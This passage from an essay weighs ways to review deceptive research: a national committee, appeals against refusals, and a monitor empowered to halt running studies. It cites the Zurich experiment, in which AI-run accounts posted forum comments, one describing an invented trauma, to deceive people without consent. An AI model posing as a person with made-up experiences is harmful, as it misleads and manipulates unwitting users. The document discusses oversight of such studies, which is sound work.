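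But if a single national committee wrongly refused a good study, the study could not run anywhere, whereas one refused by a local board may be approved by another. A government might also try to influence a committee that decides which political experiments can take place. These risks seem tolerable if the committee reviews only the few studies that deceive people without their consent, but much less so if it reviews social science in general.

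**An appeal** is the obvious remedy for Schneider's complaint that boards answer to nobody, and half of the institutions in the 1970s survey let researchers appeal. If the appeal goes to an independent body whose decision is final, that body holds the veto. But only researchers would appeal, because people like Dana can't challenge an approval they have never heard of. Suppose the first board refuses 70% of harmful studies and the appeal body, judging afresh, would also refuse 70%. If every refused team appeals, the share of harmful studies stopped falls to 49%. Letting a dissenting board member or the forum's moderators appeal against approvals would partly offset this.

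A power to halt a running study suits AI experiments particularly well, because reviewers can't read the AI's replies in advance. Monitoring needn't take long. The Zurich accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day, which an independent monitor could have read in well under an hour. The monitor would probably have seen a comment describing an invented trauma early on, and could have stopped the accounts before they posted hundreds more comments.

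A study halted early may have deceived people without producing a usable result. The power to halt a study also comes too late to protect the first people who encounter its accounts, so it can't replace a decision made before the study begins.
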